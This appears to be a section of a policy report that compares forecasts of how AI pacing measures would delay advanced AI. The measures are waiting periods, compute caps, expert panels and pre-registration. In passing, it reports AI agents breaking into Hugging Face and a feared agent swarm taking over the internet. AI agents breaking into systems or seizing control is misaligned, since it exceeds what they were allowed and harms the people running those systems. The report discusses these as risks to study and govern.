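| Colorado's AI Act | Opponents: job losses | Employment compared with similar states | Lapsed with the original law | No, because the state narrowed the law |
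| Limits on open weights | Supporters: more misuse without limits | Cyber incidents after an open model matches Claude Fable 5 | During 2027 | The baseline only, until a government adopts a limit |
| | Opponents: concentration and reliance on Chinese models | Leading companies' share of models; Chinese share of downloads | None | The baseline only, until a government adopts a limit |

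## Model-based forecasts of pauses and waiting periods

Supporters of pacing want dangerous abilities to arrive later, so the obvious thing to forecast is how many days or months a measure would delay a named ability. In the last weeks of 2026, several groups published such forecasts for measures that a leading AI company had just adopted or proposed.

### Amodei's two essays

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI systems had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thought developers could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities, and if they used the time to make AI systems behave as intended. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with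 employee-like access to each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

The claim about a year or two has a condition and an outcome but no baseline or measure of risk. Amodei came closer to a forecast in another passage, where he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those at Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. That period ends in September 2027. But he gave no probability, and if no swarm tried, it would be hard to judge what one could have done.

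Amodei (2026) published the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November. It outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trained a much more capable model. During that period, the company could not use the model to make future models more capable, and an agency could extend the wait.

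According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic also acted on its own. It will try a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment, and it delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

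Outsiders had put numbers on all three measures by 2 December.

### How the model turns a rule into a delay

Most of the numbers came from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. The model assumes that computing power grows at a fixed rate of about 2.8-fold a year. It also assumes how fast AI systems improve at research, including at "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running. These assumptions feed a loop in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI sooner. Nobody knows the right values for the assumptions, so the group runs the model many times with different values and reports the median.

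The main outputs are the dates of two milestones. The first is the full automation of AI research, when a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on the best human team without AI. The second, which the group calls TED-AI, is AI that matches or exceeds top experts at virtually every cognitive task and could therefore automate nearly all white-collar work. To forecast a rule's effects, the modellers add it to the simulation and see how far the dates move.

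A simplified feedback loop with illustrative numbers shows why a two-month wait does not simply cause a two-month delay. Suppose research now runs at 1.7 times its historical pace, and that pace doubles with each further year's worth of ordinary progress in the models researchers are using. Under the rule, researchers must wait two months before using each improvement, and meanwhile they keep using the best model already in use.

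| Progress from today, in years at the historical pace | Time to get there without a wait | Time with a two-month wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 months | 6.1 months | 1.0 month |
| 2 | 7.6 months | 9.7 months | 2.0 months |
| 3 | 8.9 months | 11.8 months | 2.9 months |
| 4 | 9.5 months | 13.2 months | 3.7 months |

The delay is small at first because the model in use is only slightly worse than the one that is waiting. As progress speeds up, a two-month wait leaves a larger gap between the two models, so the delay grows. The wait therefore delays the next generation of models slightly and later generations more.

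### The estimates

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reported the AI Futures Project's results the day after the essay. A day later, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) ran the same model with a different endpoint, superintelligence (ASI). The AI Futures Project had already published *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a forecast for a rival proposal that would let companies use no more than 15% of their computing power to make models more capable.

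| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait by law | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
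| | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | The "intelligence explosion", when AI research runs away | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

These forecasts rest on generous assumptions. For the 60 to 90 day wait, Lifland assumed that the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. The forecast for the 14-day wait depends on the wait lasting throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted it as an experiment. A rival that doesn't wait would still reach the milestones on its own schedule.

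Amodei and Lifland assess the six-week delay very differently because they are measuring different effects. Amodei was describing how much it might hurt Anthropic's competitive position. Lifland's figure of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low, is the change in when dangerous abilities arrive, and it is small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. If an announcement gives only the length of a pause, readers have to guess which of these effects it describes.

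The estimates also bear on Amodei's claim about an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals in their current form would not gain that much time. In their results, a 14-day wait gains about 2.6 days for each day of waiting, and a 60-day wait gains about 2.1. Even if the second ratio held for longer waits, a wait would have to last nearly six months to gain a year. Amodei's proposal lets an agency extend the period substantially, so the forecast is stronger evidence against the initial 60 to 90 days than against waiting periods in general.

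Critics who don't use a model can overestimate how much delay a measure causes. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticized the 14-day wait as hopelessly short. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond anyone's control and that nothing useful to the next generation happened during each wait, which gives a total delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock got 37 days, less than half as much, because research continues during the wait in their model.

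### Two results from one model

Gould and Bostock's estimate of four months for a 60-day wait falls within Lifland's range of 3.5 to 5 months. This agreement is a useful check against modelling mistakes, since two groups ran the model in much the same way and got similar answers. But it is almost no evidence that the model describes the world correctly. If the model exaggerates how much AI speeds up research, both estimates are too high. Kumar and Manning's agreement with Epoch AI had the same weakness, though they shared only a database.

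A better test is to change an assumption and see how the forecast changes. In the LessWrong post *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) took a version of the AI Futures model and split research taste into two skills. The first is choosing experiments whose results will hold up in a much larger training run, which AI can practise because the answer comes back quickly. The second is judging whether a better score means a better model for real users, which is much harder to check. In the AI Futures model, AI's taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If the second skill improves by only half a standard deviation a year, TED-AI arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 at the original rate.

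One disputed number therefore moves the baseline by 20 months, several times the largest effect that Lifland predicts for a 90-day wait. COVID-19 forecasters met the same difficulty. The size of the policy's effect also depends on that number, because a wait matters more when progress is fast.

The model's record is short and mixed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. From this the AI Futures Project calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. A 4% forecast of something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.92, where the worst possible score is 1.

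The group published that failure itself, and the evidence against the model is weaker than the score makes it look. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and a speed-up of 1.3 would put AI's contribution at only about 1.2. The group then kept the model but counted only the runs that matched the new estimate, and its members moved their forecasts for the full automation of AI research to 2027. The early December forecasts of waiting periods therefore assume conditions that the group had thought very unlikely in August.

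### A model in which waiting does nothing

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts how AI would progress if companies' computing power grew more slowly. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months.

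The argument has three steps. A model's time horizon *Y* depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also take computing power, so after a while their growth is proportional to the growth in experiments. Since both the horizon and computing power grew at steady rates in the past, it follows that

> growth rate of *Y* = *c* × growth rate of computing power

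where *c* is a constant that the past data supply. If the growth of computing power halves, the horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

To check that *c* stays constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share training methods. A single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation in the time horizons, and 95% after a correction for inefficient training. The fit is good, but two families are a small sample, and the authors do not treat the result as decisive.

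They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the years of slower growth.

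The equation applies equally well to a slowdown imposed by law, although no government caused the one in that calculation. In this equation, only computing power drives research, and AI labour is not included. A 60-day waiting period before researchers could use their newest AI model would therefore not delay research under these assumptions.

A cap on computing power would still slow progress in this model. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research, and the cap cuts that to 15%, less than a quarter as much. If the company's total computing power grows 2.8-fold a year, 15% of the total will take about 17 months to equal the original 64%, and progress eventually lags by that amount. Larsen and Dean estimate a lag of a year, using a model in which AI labour matters a great deal. The two models rest on different assumptions about what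 drives AI research, and their forecasts are roughly similar for a cap but completely different for a wait.

Evidence from 2026 favours the model with the loop. Whitfill and colleagues say their model holds only until AI labour starts to drive progress, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests this has begun. Still, anyone who doubts that estimate has a reason to prefer a cap, and supporters of waiting periods should say how much of the forecast delay depends on it. Two members of the AI Futures Project, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), compared the policies directly in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* and rated caps about equal to waits or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows progress at once and a wait slows it more later.

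### Forecasting adoption as well as effect

The estimates so far are all conditional on the rule existing, but a forecast published on 8 December 2026 is not. The funder Macroscopic Ventures asked a panel of Swift Centre forecasters how likely it was that deliberate pacing would delay TED-AI by at least 1, 6, 12 or 24 months. Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* that the panel gave a 19% chance to a delay of a year or more.

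A forecaster who gives a number like that has to judge how likely each kind of pacing is, how strictly companies would follow it, and how much time it would gain. A figure of 19% could come from someone who thinks caps work well but Congress will never pass one, or from someone who expects strict laws and thinks they will barely matter. These views have opposite implications for campaigning, which only the first would support. The AI Futures numbers are therefore more useful to a legislator deciding how to vote, while the panel's number suits someone who needs to plan for whatever happens, such as a safety researcher choosing between a two-year and a four-year project.

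The forecasters' reasons show which parts they disagreed on:

- On whether a government mandate would cause at least one month of delay, four forecasters said 25–30% and four said 55–70%. Those who expected powerful AI soonest tended to be in the lower group, since a law takes time to pass.
- The chance that a one-year delay would turn into a two-year one ranged from 17% to 80%. Much of that spread came from disagreement about how fast China would catch up if the United States slowed down alone, and about whether the two countries would reach a deal.
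- Some thought that existing voluntary measures might already have secured a month of delay. Lifland's four weeks for a 14-day wait would agree with them, if the leading companies all waited.

Combining the pooled 19% with those two extremes gives about a 3% or a 15% chance of a two-year delay. On this evidence, the extra year or two that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk is unlikely.

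Oscar also added the panel's forecast to the AI Futures Project's dates, which assume no new pacing. This made the median date for TED-AI seven to nine months later. The calculation treats pacing as equally likely however soon TED-AI would otherwise come. The forecasters thought mandates less likely if it comes very soon, so the adjustment probably overstates the delay in the fastest cases, which worry people most.

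### Scenario scrutiny

A forecast of how many months a pause would add does not show how the extra time would help. To address this, the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone who offers a policy for advanced AI should write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and keep asking what happens next. If nobody can write such a story, that is a bad sign for the policy.

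The essay lists the faults this exposes. Some proposals, such as calls for "democratic" development that never explain who would build what, do little more than appeal to a popular value. Others rely on an analogy that fails once someone spells out the details. "Win the race with China," for example, leaves open what the winner would do during its year in the lead. Many plans assume, without giving a reason, that a company or government will act against its own interests. A plan may also miss the main problem. A liability law would do little for a company that has an AI it can't trust and a Chinese rival two months behind.

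The group applied the test to its own work. While writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause, its members realised that neither side could verify the pause with existing technology, so they added an earlier crash programme to develop the means of verification. The resulting scenario, *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project), delays superintelligence until 2040. Larsen (July 2026) wrote in *Plan A* that nobody had publicly worked through a competing plan in nearly as much depth.

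A forecast for Amodei's 60-day wait would need to describe a sequence of events like the following. A company finishes a model, and outside evaluators test it for two months while research continues on the previous one. They find a serious fault, and the company fixes it before the model helps design its successor. The forecast would also have to cover what happens when the evaluators and the company disagree, and whether a rival that skipped the wait overtakes the company.

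The paper acknowledges several drawbacks of the method. A scenario follows a single path, so readers can't tell which steps the writer is sure of, and arguments get stuck on details. It takes longer to read than a list of principles, which matters to busy officials. Writing one can make the author more confident without improving their understanding. The biggest risk, according to the paper, is that people fix on one future that was never very likely. The paper also says that passing the test isn't enough to make a policy good.

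A footnote to the essay also recommends something close to a forecast. It advises anyone proposing a small measure to find a future in which the measure matters, then ask how likely that future is and how much they had to contrive the story to reach it. The essay offers only invented, simplified examples, so there is no evidence yet that policies that pass the test work better. The requirement also favours people with the time to write long scenarios, and the group that proposed it is, by its own account, far ahead of everyone else at writing them.

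### What someone could check by the end of 2027

The dates without a wait will stay unknown, but some parts of the forecasts will meet the facts within a year or so.

| Forecast | What someone could check by the end of 2027 | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: an extra year or two would greatly reduce risk | Nothing, since it has no measure of risk | The whole effect |
| Lifland; Gould and Bostock: delays from a wait | Whether companies waited; whether AI has fully automated AI research | The date without the wait |
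| Larsen and Dean: a 15% cap delays the explosion by a year | Nothing, unless a government imposes a cap | The date without the cap |
| Whitfill and colleagues: time horizons grow in proportion to computing power | Whether that relation still holds | The delay to month-long tasks, which they date to 2029 or later |
| Swift Centre panel: 19% for a year's delay | Whether a government has mandated pacing, and of what kind | How much delay it caused |

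Whether a company waited needs careful resolution criteria, even though it sounds like the easiest item. Anthropic's commitment covers each model that "advances the frontier", which leaves room for argument about which models count. It also starts the wait at the end of training, which can be hard to date because companies keep adjusting a model for a long time. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a cleaner rule. A company would file a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor, and could use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would apply as soon as a version was substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so a company couldn't avoid the rule through a series of small upgrades. Checking compliance would then only require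 comparing two dates.

The baseline is the most valuable item in the table. In November the AI Futures forecasters thought that AI would probably become able to do all AI research by itself during 2027, provided nobody slowed it substantially. If that hasn't happened by the end of 2027, supporters of pacing may credit the waiting periods. But the waits were forecast to have only a small effect, and a 14-day wait that gains two weeks can't explain a milestone that is a year late. Forecasting a small effect beforehand therefore helps guard against exaggerated claims of both success and harm.

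### Whether a delay makes anyone safer

In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project itself calls the pace of progress an "imperfect proxy" for risk. A month gained late in the process, when capable AI systems can help with safety research, is worth more than a month gained now. A cap at a constant percentage gains most of its time early, while a wait gains more of it late. Two measures with the same forecast delay could therefore have quite different effects on safety.

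Delay can even raise the total risk if the monthly risk stays the same. The same essay discusses a ceiling on risk of roughly 1% a month for each of three leading companies. At that ceiling, the chance of catastrophe would be 42% over 18 months and 66% over three years. Halving the monthly risk would keep the three-year total at about 40%, so doubling the period would lower the total risk only if it cut the monthly risk by more than about half.

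*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Taking power from capabilities research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new ability arrives, but it prolongs exposure to the risks of existing abilities. Taking power from customers doesn't change when new abilities arrive. In the main case, moving customers' computing power into safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. With a lower starting risk, it cuts the chance from 25% to 14%. The best rule tested that also slowed capabilities research reduced the chance by at most one more percentage point.

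In the model, the first of those policies removes about a third of the risk, although a forecaster who looked only at dates would report that it achieved nothing. Those percentages depend on assumptions about how fast safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. Gan's model also limits how long the regulator may delay any ability, so the result doesn't count against pauses of many years. Lifland thinks a slowdown of that length is necessary to make the risk very small, and he expects it would need an international agreement because the American lead over China is much shorter.

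Amodei's case for pacing depends on what developers do with the time, so his supporters could forecast that directly. They might predict that in at least one of Anthropic's next four 14-day waits, testers will find a fault serious enough to postpone the model's use in research. Embedded evaluators could report whether they did. If a year of waits produced no such finding, the models might be sound or the tests might be too short. annawang expects some problems, such as misbehaviour by swarms or over long tasks, to take longer to appear. A supporter who agrees should forecast more findings from a 60-day wait than from a 14-day one. A regulator could test this by varying the length of the wait from model to model.

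## Pre-registered predictions and forecasting panels

Pre-registration means publicly recording a dated prediction, and the method of checking it, before anyone knows the result. For example, a supporter of waiting periods who predicts how many faults testers will find should record the number before the tests begin. Social scientists, two governments and a large charitable funder already run schemes that do part of this.

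### Schemes that record predictions or plans

In 2019 the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt called for researchers to collect forecasts of their results in advance, and the Social Science Prediction Platform puts that idea into practice. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, 2020) gives three uses for these forecasts. They stop people from claiming afterwards that they already knew the answer, help researchers who can test only a few treatments choose among many, and make a finding of no effect more useful because readers can compare it with what experts expected instead of with zero. For example, if experts had expected an audit rule to halve the number of AI incidents, a study that found no change would be worth publishing.

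Research teams post descriptions of their studies on the Social Science Prediction Platform, and forecasters predict how large the effects will be. The platform pays a panel of regular forecasters and ranks the best on a public leaderboard. Participation is voluntary, but the *Journal of Development Economics* encourages authors to post a study once it has accepted their design, and two American foundations invite researchers with new grants to do so. The site lists 150 studies and 76,313 predictions. Most of the studies concern social programmes, but some concern laws, including age-verification rules for adult websites.

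In a pilot, DellaVigna and colleagues tested whether the design of a forecasting form affects the answers. They collected 772 predictions from 106 people about three trials in Africa, measured in standard deviations so that different outcomes could be compared. The average prediction was 0.16, close to the average of 0.12 that Vivalt had found across 635 results from development programmes. But people whose slider ran from −1 to +1 predicted 0.21, while those whose slider ran from −0.5 to +0.5 predicted 0.12, so the wider scale raised the forecast by three-quarters. The design of a form for forecasting an AI law's effects could shift the numbers in the same way, even if the forecasters answered honestly.

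The US and British governments have schemes for publishing planned evaluations, but neither requires officials to predict the results, so there are no forecasts to score. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 requires large US agencies to publish a plan each year describing the important evaluations they will start and the questions each will address. In Britain, departments enter their planned, current and finished evaluations in a registry run by the government's Evaluation Task Force. Publishing these plans makes it harder for officials to quietly drop an awkward study.

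The funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began recording numerical forecasts of events that bear on its grants in early 2016. For example, staff who investigate a grant might write that they are 70% confident that the recipient will reach a milestone within a year. Prieto (2022) reviewed these forecasts in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, mainly testing their calibration, meaning whether things that people call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

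Staff were overconfident when they gave probabilities above 90%. Across the whole range, Prieto found only weak evidence of overconfidence, and forecasts with longer deadlines were no less accurate. These results need some discounting because the person who made a forecast usually scored it too, and the scored forecasts were not a random sample. A reader of the review suggested that staff who want a grant approved might inflate their numbers. A legislator would face the same temptation. Prieto had the impression that decision-makers treat the forecasts as one piece of evidence among several.

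| Scheme | Who must predict | What becomes public | Who scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Science Prediction Platform | Nobody; researchers and forecasters volunteer | Study descriptions, a leaderboard, analyses of accuracy | The platform's researchers |
| US evaluation plans | Nobody; large agencies must list planned evaluations | The plans | Nobody, as there is no prediction |
| UK evaluation registry | Nobody; departments enter their evaluations | Details of the evaluations | Nobody, as there is no prediction |
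| Open Philanthropy | Staff often do, when they recommend a grant | Summary statistics, in 2022 | Usually the forecaster |

None of these schemes covers the people who propose a law. The prediction platform comes closest in method, because its forecasts concern the effect of an intervention, which researchers later measure.

### Predicting what a measure will do

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the platform's first 100 projects, which drew 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field did not help. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

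These errors are regular enough to correct. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to forecasters with good records. For example, if a panel expects a law to cut the time companies take to fix a flaw by 12 days, and its past forecasts averaged 1.5 times the actual effect, the corrected forecast is a cut of 8 days. Nobody can make this correction for AI policy yet, because it requires a record of forecasts and results in the same field.

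One reason for the optimism is that published studies overstate effects. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people, by two American "nudge units", teams that test small changes such as reworded letters. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, or 8% of the starting level. In academic journals the average was 8.7 points, or 33%, so an official who read only the journals would have expected an effect about six times as large as the units found. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of that gap to selective publication, which small samples make worse.

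Experts also struggle to pick the best of many similar measures. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman et al., 2021) tested 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise, which thirty scientists had helped design, on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. About 45% of the programmes worked, raising weekly visits by 9% to 27%, but impartial judges could not predict which would do best. Another study tested 22 text messages about flu vaccination on nearly 690,000 Walmart pharmacy customers. The messages raised vaccination by 2 percentage points on average. The most effective one told people that a vaccine was "waiting for you", which neither experts nor members of the public had expected to do best.

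Other studies are more favourable to experts. DellaVigna and Pope compared 18 ways of motivating nearly 10,000 online workers and asked 314 experts to predict the results. The predictions were highly correlated with the outcomes. *Predicting replicability* (2021) pooled four projects in which researchers bet on whether published findings would hold up when somebody repeated the experiment, and the markets were right about 73% of 103 findings. Experts probably did better in these studies because they can tell a strong motivator from a weak one, or a shaky finding from a solid one, whereas the 54 exercise programmes in the gym study differed by amounts too small for anyone to judge by intuition. Experts may therefore be better at predicting the effect of requiring a licence than the difference between a 30-day and a 60-day wait.

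Forecasters also have trouble predicting compliance. Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues (2023), in *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, asked doctoral students, professors and policy practitioners to predict how many people in a field trial would comply and how large the effect would be. The predictions were inaccurate. Official assessments of safety rules have also misjudged compliance, and compliance with an AI law that a dozen companies could interpret differently would be harder to predict than compliance in a field trial.

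### A trial of AI assistance

The experiment most relevant to AI policy took place in 2025, when Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to work with the internet alone or with the internet and several AI models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people beforehand to predict what share of each group would complete all three tasks.

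| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages amount to about five successes without AI and four with it. If the superforecasters' 16% had been right, the chance of seeing so few successes with AI would have been under half a percent, so chance is unlikely to explain even the best group's error. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. In the simulated worlds of ForecastBench-Sim, AI models usually got the direction of an effect right and its size wrong. Here the median human forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate. The trial found no benefit, though it was too small to rule out a modest one.

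The study also measured how this result changed forecasts of a harm that nobody can test quickly. Before the results came out, the median forecaster put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, at 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. They also gave estimates for the case where a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, and the median rose to 0.7%.

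This approach could work for disputed AI rules. Before a trial's results come out, each side would state what it expects and how much each possible result would change its estimate of the danger. A supporter of strict biological safeguards could not then dismiss a null result as irrelevant, nor could an opponent dismiss a large effect. Parry and colleagues also recorded forecasts for future repeats. The median forecast success rate for the AI group was 7% for 2026 and 11% for 2030.

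### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, unlike a single survey, the same people answer many questions and are scored for accuracy. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, proposed using tournaments to settle political disputes that rest on vague predictions. A tournament sponsored by US intelligence agencies had shown that people can give useful probabilities even for events that look unique. Drawing on research into accountability, they suggested, as a possibility for future work, that tournaments might also make opponents less polarised, since people who expect to be scored have a reason to consider the other side's evidence.

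Vague language can mislead decision-makers. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion's chance of success at 30%, but they told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*). The same paper cites a 2018 study in which precise forecasts became less accurate when researchers replaced them with broad ranges.

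Open Philanthropy credits Tetlock's work on forecasting tournaments with showing that selecting the best forecasters, training them and combining their answers improves forecasts. The largest test so far covers about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that events happened about as often as the crowds predicted, although the forecasts were systematically biased in some of the highest-stakes areas.

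Most of this evidence concerns questions that close within months, and accuracy falls as the forecast period lengthens. In Tetlock's early research, political experts' predictions approached chance about five years out. Forecasts about slow-moving subjects stay accurate for longer. Tetlock and colleagues later checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 and found that specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons over periods as long as 25 years. Specialists had no such advantage in predicting changes to national borders, where accuracy also fell faster.

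Long-range forecasts outside research projects are hard to grade. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for a track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and learned little, partly because many were too imprecise to judge. Precise forecasts can also be hard to evaluate. In 2005, a survey of 79 security experts gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.04, but the true chance could still have been 20%. A forecast that an AI treaty will prevent a catastrophe by 2050 combines a long horizon with a rare event, and tournaments provide little evidence that such forecasts are accurate.

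### Panels that forecast policies

In 2023 the forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which had just called for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments, held a two-day workshop on AI policy. Metaculus brought together about 20 professional forecasters and subject experts. The participants started with four scenarios for 2030 that differed in how fast AI advanced and how well companies and countries cooperated. They then listed developments that would push the world toward each scenario, matched those developments with policies, and wrote forecasting questions.

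The panel estimated the chance that more than ten actors would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, with and without policies that control AI hardware. The two medians were 51% and 68%, a difference of 17 percentage points. An actor counted as being at the forefront if it had carried out a training run within a factor of ten of the one that produced transformative AI. This is a proper pair of conditional forecasts with a written definition, but only five or six people answered each question on average, so one person's change of mind could move the median noticeably. The panel also did not put a number on whether having fewer actors would make the world safer.

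The workshop also produced a definition that a law should avoid. It counted a disaster as a "moderate catastrophe" if it led a head of state, or another senior figure from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, to express concern publicly. This is easy to check, but it measures how politicians react. A law that made politicians more attentive to AI could increase the number of disasters that meet the definition even if the danger stayed the same.

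Williams and colleagues ran a much larger study of nuclear policy for the Forecasting Research Institute, with 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys. Participants estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%. Participants then estimated how far each of six policies would reduce that risk, how likely governments were to adopt it, and how much spending $500 million to promote it would raise the chance of adoption.

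The two favourites were a secure communications network between the leaders of nuclear-armed states, and "failsafe reviews", in which each state looks for ways its weapons might be used by accident or mistake. The experts expected funding to raise the network's chance of adoption by 10 percentage points, and the network to cut the 5% risk by 25%. Funding the network would therefore reduce the risk by roughly 10% × 25% × 5% = 0.125 percentage points. With at least 10 million deaths at stake, that is an expected saving of about 12,500 lives.

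| Policy | Group | Cut in risk | Chance of adoption, without and with $500 million | Expected lives saved by the funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications network | Experts | 25% | 15%, 25% | 12,500 |
| | Superforecasters | 15% | 10%, 18% | 1,200 |
| Failsafe reviews | Experts | 20% | 15%, 30% | 15,000 |
| | Superforecasters | 10% | 7%, 10% | 300 |

Multiplying medians is crude, because the person with the median view on one question may hold an unusual view on another. Still, the table shows how a funder benefits from asking for separate forecasts of adoption and effect. The failsafe reviews are a slightly better investment based on the experts' forecasts, but the network is four times better based on the superforecasters'. Most of that reversal comes from the two groups' disagreement about whether $500 million would persuade governments, which is a question more about politics than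 nuclear weapons.

The forecasts of adoption can be scored fairly soon, because they concern decisions that governments would take within three years of the survey, but nobody will ever observe the reduction in risk. The two groups' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of five, but they gave similar estimates of how much all six policies together would reduce it. The median expert thought the policies would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42%.

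### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute applied the same approach to AI and biology. Its *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) summarises the answers of 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without conditions and then under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

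The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The experts assessed safeguards in a different scenario, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median estimate of the risk was 1.25% in that scenario, and fell to 0.4% if AI companies guarded against attempts to bypass their models' restrictions and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. On these numbers, the safeguards remove almost nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. A legislator could use that estimate directly because it covers specific measures and includes the risk with and without them.

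Most participants in the study expected that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute, working with the biosecurity group SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025. The experts' conditional forecast implied a yearly risk of about 1.5% from then on. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters that autumn, the median forecast for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the old baseline.

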